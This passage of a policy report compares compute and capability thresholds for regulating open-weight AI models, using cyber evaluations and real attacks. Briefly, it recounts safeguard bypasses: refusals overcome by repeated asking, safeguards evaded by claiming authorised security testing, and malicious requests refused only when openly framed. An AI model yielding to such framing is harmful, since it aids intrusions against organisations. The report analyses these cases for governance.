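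The GLM-5.3 results are still worth taking seriously. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly match those that AISI and CAISI obtained, so its method doesn't seem to inflate scores in general. CAISI's first test of GLM-5.2 gave 21 percent instead of 24, but that three-point difference is small compared with a gain of 30 points. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 still scored 78.8 percent after Ding and Wu reviewed a complete run and excluded doubtful passes. An independent repeat of the ExploitBench result would settle more, because the largest gains were on that test.

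If the 54.4 percent is accurate, open models may have made part of the jump that AISI could not predict. CAISI measured 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, which appeared four months before GLM-5.3. The two evaluators used different setups, so the scores are only roughly comparable. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, other closed models had moved further ahead.

### What the models refuse

Safeguards hardly impeded any of these tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Kimi K3 attempted both the exploits and the network attack.

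GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how testers framed the request. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. An attacker is unlikely to announce a criminal purpose, so the ExploitBench tasks are closer to real use than the openly malicious requests. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Next Web, GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's offensive tasks, and SaferAI placed it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity and biology.

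The capability scores are more reliable because the model didn't refuse the tasks, but they may still understate its best performance. CAISI left the model's trained safeguards in place, and neither institute trained an open model further for attacks, whereas OpenAI did so with gpt-oss.

Irregular, a third evaluator, ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It tested the model on self-contained technical tasks, whole attack scenarios and open-ended research on real targets. GLM-5.2 did best on the self-contained tasks, including three that required it to combine several steps and change its approach after a failure. This agrees with AISI's finding that the model trails further behind on long attacks.

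### DeepSeek models in real attacks

Attackers can combine models with other software. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* that a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX, a hacking scaffold, with a DeepSeek model and another commercial model.

In the 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. A main agent divided the work among other agents, which recorded their findings in a shared store. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

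It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside the networks of nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company also told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140 organisations, but that count includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence.

The campaign is strong evidence that AI let a small team work faster and on more targets at once. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that one operator can probably try a wider range of techniques against more targets than would be feasible by hand. CrowdStrike sells protection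 against such attacks, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger, but its evidence includes transcripts recovered from the operation.

The attackers also used far more inference compute than evaluators usually allow. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens, 14 times AISI's limit for an attempt on its simulated network. If the model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, these tokens would have cost about $2,400 at the prices CAISI listed if none were cached from earlier requests, or about $20 if all were. An intelligence service could easily afford even the higher amount, so tests run under AISI's limit may understate what a determined group can do with the same weights.

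The case provides much less evidence about whether the DeepSeek model gave the attackers abilities they would otherwise have lacked. They mostly used familiar techniques. In one attack, on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a 2022 file containing authentication keys that the body had apparently never changed. Nobody compared the group's results with what the same people would have achieved over the same 11 days without AI, or with a closed model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

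The role of open weights is also uncertain. It is unclear from the accounts of the campaign which DeepSeek version the attackers used or whether they ran it on their own machines. If they used DeepSeek's online service, publishing the weights made no difference to this campaign and DeepSeek could in principle have cut them off, whereas nobody could have cut off their access to a downloaded copy.

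Other attackers have used closed models. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, CrowdStrike found that four hacking groups active between May and August relied largely on versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek models. The groups often got past the safeguards by claiming that the work was authorised security testing. In separate attacks on targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, the security company Deepwatch found operators using DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. It is hard to attribute the results in these cases to open-weight or closed models alone.

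A before-and-after comparison by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has the same difficulty. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports TeamT5's finding that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The increase could also reflect new orders or more staff, and TeamT5 could not always identify which model the groups used.

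### Where the thresholds fall

Comparing these results with the legal thresholds requires estimating the models' training compute. Developers have trained even small language models on 10 to 36 trillion tokens. If Moonshot and Mistral trained on a number of tokens in this range, the usual formula, applied to the active parameters given earlier, yields 6 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Kimi K3 and 3 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 4.

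GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have about 753 billion parameters in total, but the share they use for each token is unconfirmed. Kimi K3 uses about 4 percent, based on the total of 2.8 trillion parameters reported in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026), and Mistral Large 4 uses about 5 percent. At similar shares, the GLM models would use 28 to 39 billion parameters for each token, and their pre-training would have taken between 1.7 × 10^24 and 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

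OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, another mixture of experts, is much smaller. Even if it used a tenth of its roughly 120 billion parameters for each token, it would have to be trained on about 140 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The table has no estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro because its active parameter count and training token count are both unconfirmed.

None of these totals comes from a developer. They also leave out post-training, which the EU counts, so the true figures could be higher.

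| Model and release | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 | Strongest cyber result from outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Unconfirmed | Probably below | Almost certainly below | None confirmed; in OpenAI's own tests it completed no cyber range without hints |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | UK AISI: level with Opus 4.5 on short tasks, below Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network |
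| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 1.7 to 8.5 × 10^24 | Probably below | Almost certainly below | UK AISI and CAISI: 24% on ExploitBench, step 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 | Could be either | Almost certainly below | UK AISI and CAISI: 32% on ExploitBench, step 17 of 32, one full attack in ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Same as GLM-5.2 | Depends on post-training | Probably below | Ding and Wu: 78.8% on CyberGym after excluding doubtful passes |
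| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | 3 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | Could be either | Almost certainly below | None confirmed |

These models are all almost certainly below the American threshold of 10^26. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, and Mistral Large 4 more than 300 trillion. The threshold would therefore put gpt-oss-120b, which failed every simulated network, in the same class as Kimi K3, which completed one. Even the developer of a model above 10^26 might avoid California's heavier duties, which apply only to large frontier developers. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the amount required for that status in 2026.

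The European threshold works somewhat better. Four of the models had appeared by July, and for three of them, capability seems to rise with training compute. gpt-oss-120b is the smallest and weakest, GLM-5.2 is in the middle, and Kimi K3 is the largest and strongest. The fourth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, can't be ranked this way because its compute is unconfirmed. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on more than about 16 trillion tokens, the 10^25 threshold would also separate it from the other two. But gpt-oss-120b was almost a year older than GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so part of its weakness may come from older training methods.

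GLM-5.3 is an exception to this order. It shares a base model with GLM-5.2 and probably took less pre-training compute than Kimi K3, yet by Z.ai's figures it is much better at exploiting flaws than either. A law that counted only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler proposed, could not distinguish GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2. The EU also counts post-training, so its threshold of 10^25 FLOP might separate them. If pre-training took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, post-training would have to add 18 percent to reach the threshold. If pre-training took only 1.7 × 10^24, post-training would have to use almost five times as much compute as pre-training did.

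If GLM-5.3's total training compute stayed below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could still designate the model on other grounds, but it would have to identify it from its test results.

Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and the missing compute figures could change several entries in the table. A developer knows its own total and has to notify the Commission if it crosses the threshold, but an outside researcher who suspects that it should have notified may have only a wide range of estimates to go on. Because the researcher can download an open-weight model and test it, outsiders can check its dangerous capabilities more directly than its training compute, although the tests are expensive and imperfect.

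A threshold that caught the strongest open model could still miss one that attackers find good enough. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests and came out months before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But Deepwatch found attackers using it in real attacks, where human operators and other software can make up for some of its weaknesses.

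## Thresholds based on measured capability

A capability threshold imposes duties or limits on a model because of what it can do, regardless of its training compute. Such a threshold could separate GLM-5.3 from its weaker predecessor GLM-5.2, and it would not affect a huge model that is useless to attackers. The drawback is that nobody can calculate in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. Someone has to design a test, run it well and decide which result is too dangerous.

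### From a harm to a release decision

The process starts with a harm specific enough to test for, such as two programmers with $10,000 taking over a hospital's network. "Cyberattacks" would be too broad, but this example specifies an attacker, a budget and a target, so evaluators can choose a test that resembles it, such as a simulated hospital network. They then set a pass mark, the highest score at which the developer may release the model, and lower it by a margin for error. The developer or an outside evaluator tests the model before release, and a score above the mark leads to a consequence known in advance, such as limiting access to approved users. Setting the consequence early helps because a developer with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong incentive to argue that a bad result is acceptable.

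Many developers have voluntary policies of this form. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them as nested if-then commitments. A developer may restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and withhold it from the public if it crosses a higher one, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Nearly all the policies published by April 2026 had triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether companies would keep these commitments under commercial pressure.

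Zhang's main complaint is that developers often leave the attacker vague. He proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Otherwise, two evaluators can test the same model and disagree about its danger because one has a novice in mind and the other a state agency. A novice gains most from a model that can run a whole attack alone, while an agency may gain more from one that speeds up a single step its experts find tedious.

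The pass mark also determines how many attempts the evaluators need. If a model fails every one of n independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the 95 percent confidence level, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a model fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent would take 59 straight failures, and showing that it is below 1 percent would take 299. An attempt on AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so those runs would cost about $2,700 and $13,800. Errors caused by bad luck are therefore among the cheaper ones to guard against. More attempts don't help if the scaffold is poor or the test only loosely resembles the harm.

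### The margin when release is permanent

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends that tests before an open release trigger action at a lower level of capability than they would for a closed model, because a developer that publishes weights has to allow in advance for whatever people will do to them later. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. The framework uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger precautions.

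Tse and colleagues would set the margin based on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the result. They say nobody had previously set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Z.ai has an interest in rules it can accept, but a lower trigger for open releases is stricter on its own products.

A simple model shows how the parts of the margin combine. If ability is measured as a time horizon, the factors multiply:

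release mark = dangerous horizon ÷ (test error × gain from modification × gain from later methods)

Suppose experts decide that a model is too dangerous once it can reliably complete attacks that take a specialist eight hours, and suppose that each of the three factors is two, a number invented for illustration. For a closed model, whose developer can measure the effect of new methods as they appear, only the test error might matter, and the threshold would be four hours. For an open-weight model, all three factors would apply, and the threshold would be one hour. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a factor of eight is about 14 months of progress, so developers would have to stop publishing weights more than a year before their models reached the dangerous level.

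The right size for the modification factor is very uncertain. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking gained almost nothing. Z.ai reports that its further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2 more than doubled the score on ExploitBench in about two months. Few attackers could do what Z.ai did, but another company could do it and publish the resulting model. Developers can replace part of the guess with a measurement by fine-tuning the model for attacks before they test it.

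A developer can also raise the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous by giving defenders time to prepare. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before the release. The delay could help only organisations that repair flaws within days.

### Designation in the EU

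The EU AI Act already allows the Commission to classify models by capability. Under Article 51(1)(b), it can decide that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has yet designated a model this way.

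Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including training compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data. Other criteria relate more directly to danger: benchmark results, how autonomously the model acts, how easily it learns new tasks, and what tools it can use. The rest concern the model's reach. For example, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

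The Annex sets no threshold score for any test, so a developer can't tell beforehand which cyber score would lead to designation. The Commission can therefore respond to abilities that nobody foresaw, but the developer also has plenty to dispute. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision.

Two of the criteria suit open-weight models poorly. People who download weights don't have to register with anyone, so a model could spread widely with almost no registered users. Comparison with the most advanced models is also a poor test, as it is when a developer contests the compute presumption, because a model can be dangerous without matching the best closed one. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's impact, which is hard to demonstrate before anyone has used it.

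Timing is an even bigger problem. A developer below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission, which may learn of the model only on the day its weights are released, when it is too late for designation. A staged release like Mistral's for Large 4 might give the AI Office or the panel a chance to test a model during the weeks when it is available only through an API. To complete a designation in that time, they would need to have the tests and legal reasoning largely ready.

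### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

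OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. For a closed model, those safeguards can include monitoring, filters and limits on who gets the most sensitive functions. An open release would need protections that withstand further training, and no known method provides them for offensive cyber skill. In practice, then, a developer would have to keep the weights private once a model reached High. At Critical, the developer would also have to treat theft of the weights as equivalent to publishing them, since a thief could do everything a downloader could.

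OpenAI's release of gpt-oss followed this logic, since the company published the weights after its own worst-case tests left the model below High.

Evaluators also have to translate the definitions into tests. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so Kimi K3's single success on one of them does not establish that it can attack a "reasonably well-defended" target. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, so GLM-5.3's score there is evidence about its ability to exploit flaws but not to discover them. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether either model reaches High.

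### China's draft export ban

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. According to Ding and Anderson, large language models that the authorities consider "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad.

The first part of the draft defines a threshold by what a tool can attack, regardless of how its developer made it. This is close to the harm that governments fear, but the list of targets doesn't separate dangerous tools from others very well. Ministries, power companies and hospitals often run the same operating systems and network equipment, so a model that can break into one can usually try the others. Depending on how officials read the rule, it could cover most models that are good at hacking or only those that someone has shown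 to work against a protected target. The term "world-leading" is relative, like the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

Putting weights on a website that foreigners can reach would presumably count as an export, so the ban would in effect prohibit the open release of any model it covered. It would not restrict use of the model inside China, and groups there could still use it to attack foreign targets.

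Several Chinese companies restricted their model releases in November. Alibaba introduced the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models would become capable enough in cyber to do actual harm. Ding and Anderson present the releases as following the government's proposal. But Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August, before the proposal, so the developers had other reasons for caution too.

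Alibaba's choice is easy to verify, because anyone can check whether the weights are available. Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of Tencent's or Moonshot's reductions. The method of reduction matters, because attackers can undo refusal training far more easily than they can teach a model what it never learned. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk. His assessment may be too optimistic for cybersecurity, where most of the useful skill comes from ordinary programming.

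Evaluators could check such a reduction by giving Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same tests. The reduction would be real if Kimi K3.1 Pro scored far below Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, even after testers fine-tuned the newer model for attacks.

### Three bills in the US Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals to regulate advanced models by testing them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

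| Proposal | Who tests | What the model must meet | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | Power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The Secretary of Commerce can block release |

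The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence. A developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. This suits open weights because release is the only step that nobody can reverse. With only a power to block, the government would have to notice a danger and act before the upload.

The SAFE AI Act draft would require models to be tested even before a company used them internally. Its sponsors say it would provide civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability, the lag AISI estimated,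 they would by then have matched every closed model that existed when the bill passed.

Of the three proposals, the FRONTIER Act has the clearest coverage rules, in the version that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, describes three tiers in the bill. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. Only very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an independent organisation to judge whether their framework was adequate. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about 2 percent of the $5 billion threshold. It is uncertain whether the revised bill keeps these tiers, and the coverage rules of the other two proposals are unconfirmed.

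If the tiers survive, the developer of what may be the best open-weight model for exploiting software would not face the closest examination. A measured-capability rule can fail this way when lawmakers use size to decide who has to take the test. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, has a similar filter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At $4.50 per H100 hour, the first condition amounts to a compute threshold of about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers.

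Hashim and colleagues don't discuss how the three main proposals treat open weights. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 explicitly counted an open-source release as deployment and prohibited deployment unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill used compute to select the models whose capabilities would be examined.

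None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on advanced models, but a Republican president makes their scope and timing uncertain.

### Decisions about named models

The US government has already restricted two models without any published threshold. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June and access returned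 the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

An executive order issued ten days before the directive stated that it created no mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system anyway. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, members of both parties asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to identify the legal authority, the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access. In August, a group of senators asked the administration what standards it uses to decide that a model is too risky to release (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

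When officials name a specific model instead of setting a threshold, they can act within days on evidence that no test designer anticipated. But other developers don't learn what would bring them the same treatment, so they can't plan their tests around it.

The directive worked because Anthropic ran the models itself and could turn them off. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, a June directive would have changed little, because people around the world would already have had copies. American export rules generally exempt information that anyone can obtain. Gomes notes that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

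A government could instead require a licence before publication. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who obtained the weights, which would end open access. It adds that the control would still do little about domestic misuse. Both points are correct, but ending open access is the purpose of the rule for a model just above a capability threshold, so the first objection applies only to using the rule for models below the threshold. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points.

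Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would not slow China and would send governments, universities and small companies to Chinese models. That was a strong argument while Chinese developers published nearly everything. China's draft ban and Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights weaken it, because Chinese open-weight models may disappear as well. They also make it easier to imagine some agreement between the two governments on what not to publish. Mistral and other developers outside both countries would remain.

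### Whether the tests can bear the weight

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. He doubted that any amount of investment would change this soon. That month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that clear assurances against such risks might soon be impossible.

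A regulator can respond by treating a model as over the capability threshold unless evaluators can rule that out. This is tolerable for closed models, since the consequence may be extra monitoring that the developer can later relax. For open-weight models, the consequence is that the developer can't release the weights, perhaps because the test was poor. The rule would at least give the developer a reason to pay for better tests, which it lacks if release is allowed when results are uncertain.

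Developers may also test weakly, either on purpose or through lack of effort. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, compares AI with medicines, where companies run clinical trials under a regulator's rules. She argues that outside auditing is often limited because most people able to evaluate advanced models work for the companies that make them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September to require independent audits and to have the government set the standards.

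Supporters of outside testing disagree about who should do it. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, favours licensed private organisations because adequate tests don't exist yet and a paid market would attract people to invent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government body could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading laboratories. It adds that a testing requirement is only as strong as the staff and tools of the agency behind it. Government testing has the better record for open-weight models so far. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, although no law would have let them stop the release. A foreign company also has less reason to hire an American verifier than to accept a free test.

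Even with perfect tests, people would disagree about where to set the threshold. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and only a federal judge in Washington could give the order. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

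The word "imminent" would cause particular trouble with open weights. On the day of release, the danger may depend on what someone adds months later, so a judge could find that no harm is imminent. By the time harm is imminent, an order to the developer would be useless. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) used a different standard for judging a developer's precautions, under which risk mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. This standard takes the benefits of open models into account, but two assessors could weigh cheap software for millions of people against a small chance of disaster and reach opposite answers. A score on a named test is cruder but much easier to apply. Lawmakers could debate benefits and harms when they choose the score, and evaluators would only have to measure it.

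### Cost, speech and concentration

Testing every model would be too expensive, as defenders of compute thresholds point out. The computing for several hundred attempts to break into a simulated network may cost less than a used car, but the network, the fine-tuning and the specialists who check the results cost far more. Regulators would therefore still need a first filter to decide which models to test, and the American proposals mostly use size. A short automated test of hacking skill could also serve, but a developer could train its model to do badly on it.

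Requiring a licence to publish weights may also conflict with freedom of speech, at least in the United States. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on expression, but it later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech. A researcher could argue that weights, like source code, communicate results to other researchers.

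The reply is that weights are mostly functional rather than expressive. Programmers read source code to understand it, but nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. In 2001, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked films, because the order targeted what the software did, not any idea it expressed. A capability threshold fits that reasoning better than a compute threshold, since it applies only to models that can perform a specified harmful act. The restriction would be easier to defend if the standard were precise and a court could review a refusal quickly. A general approval requirement with vague criteria and no deadline would be much more vulnerable. Anthropic's draft requires a judge from the start, and the July FRONTIER Act provided for administrative and some judicial review.

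Critics also fear that testing rules will strengthen the largest companies. In an example from amuse on X, only three firms may inspect a city's bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage stops new bridges as effectively as a ban would. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors anticipated this concern and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the market for assessors every year. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, accepts that many of the safety concerns are sincere, but notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper open-weight rivals.

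That interest is a reason to distrust the companies' choice of pass mark, but it doesn't make a dangerous open model safe. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their benefits don't entitle them to an exemption from duties to reduce risk. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread.

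Governments could pay for the tests and set deadlines for the results, which would remove most of the disadvantage for small developers whose models pass, but they can't remove the effect on developers whose models fail. Only companies that keep their weights private could offer models above the threshold, so the rule would by design concentrate the most capable models in those companies. Requiring these companies to give hospitals, security researchers and foreign institutions supervised access would reduce the harm, but those users would still depend on a company that can cut them off.

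## Revising the number and adding other tests

Regulators need an easy way to choose which models to test, and they still mostly use compute. They could keep the compute threshold up to date, or combine it with other facts about the developer, the model or its users.

### Who can change the figures

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object in time. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to do this "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, but more efficient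 hardware is a reason to raise it because more developers can then exceed it with ordinary models.

The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure, and no later change is confirmed. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Those priorities are unhelpful for open-weight models, because the Commission relies on the criteria to designate a model below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

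California and New York wrote 10^26 into their statutes. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. No change to either state's figure is confirmed.

Federal proposals would divide this power differently. Biometric Update reports that the 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 figure, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That could take as long as passing a new law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would instead have the Department of Homeland Security update its definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year. This is faster, but a developer could start a training run under one definition and finish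 it under another.

### A framework for reviewing the number

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model that has reached a particular level of ability. A regulator would first decide how many models it can evaluate properly, then set the threshold so that about that many exceed it until the next review. Training compute for the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for compute to roughly double.

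If evaluations keep showing little risk in models above the threshold, the regulator should raise it. The regulator should also publish the range it expects for future thresholds so that developers can plan their training runs, which typically take two to six months.

Erben and colleagues consider three ways to make the adjustments:

- A dynamic threshold would follow the largest known training run automatically, for example at one tenth of its compute. It would take little work to update, but developers could not be sure where it would be when they finished training.
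- Regular reviews would give experts and companies time to submit evidence. However, developers could time their releases around the reviews, and six months is a long time in this field.
- Ongoing assessment by a permanent expert body would respond fastest and build up expertise, but it needs more staff and could surprise developers.

Their summary recommends reviews twice a year, while the detailed analysis leans towards ongoing assessment. The two are compatible if a permanent body can call an early review. All three methods give leading companies a reason to disclose information selectively to influence the threshold.

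Their immediate advice was to raise the European figure to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. This would have a serious drawback for open-weight models, because all six compared earlier, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are probably or almost certainly below 10^26. The Commission could still designate them individually, but their developers would not have to notify it before publishing the weights.

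Erben and colleagues also write that compute thresholds would become useless for prevention if developers kept reusing the same base model and improving it through later training that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. GLM-5.3 may be an example, since Z.ai says it improved on GLM-5.2 only through later training, but the amount of compute used for that training is unconfirmed.

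### Raising the figure or lowering it

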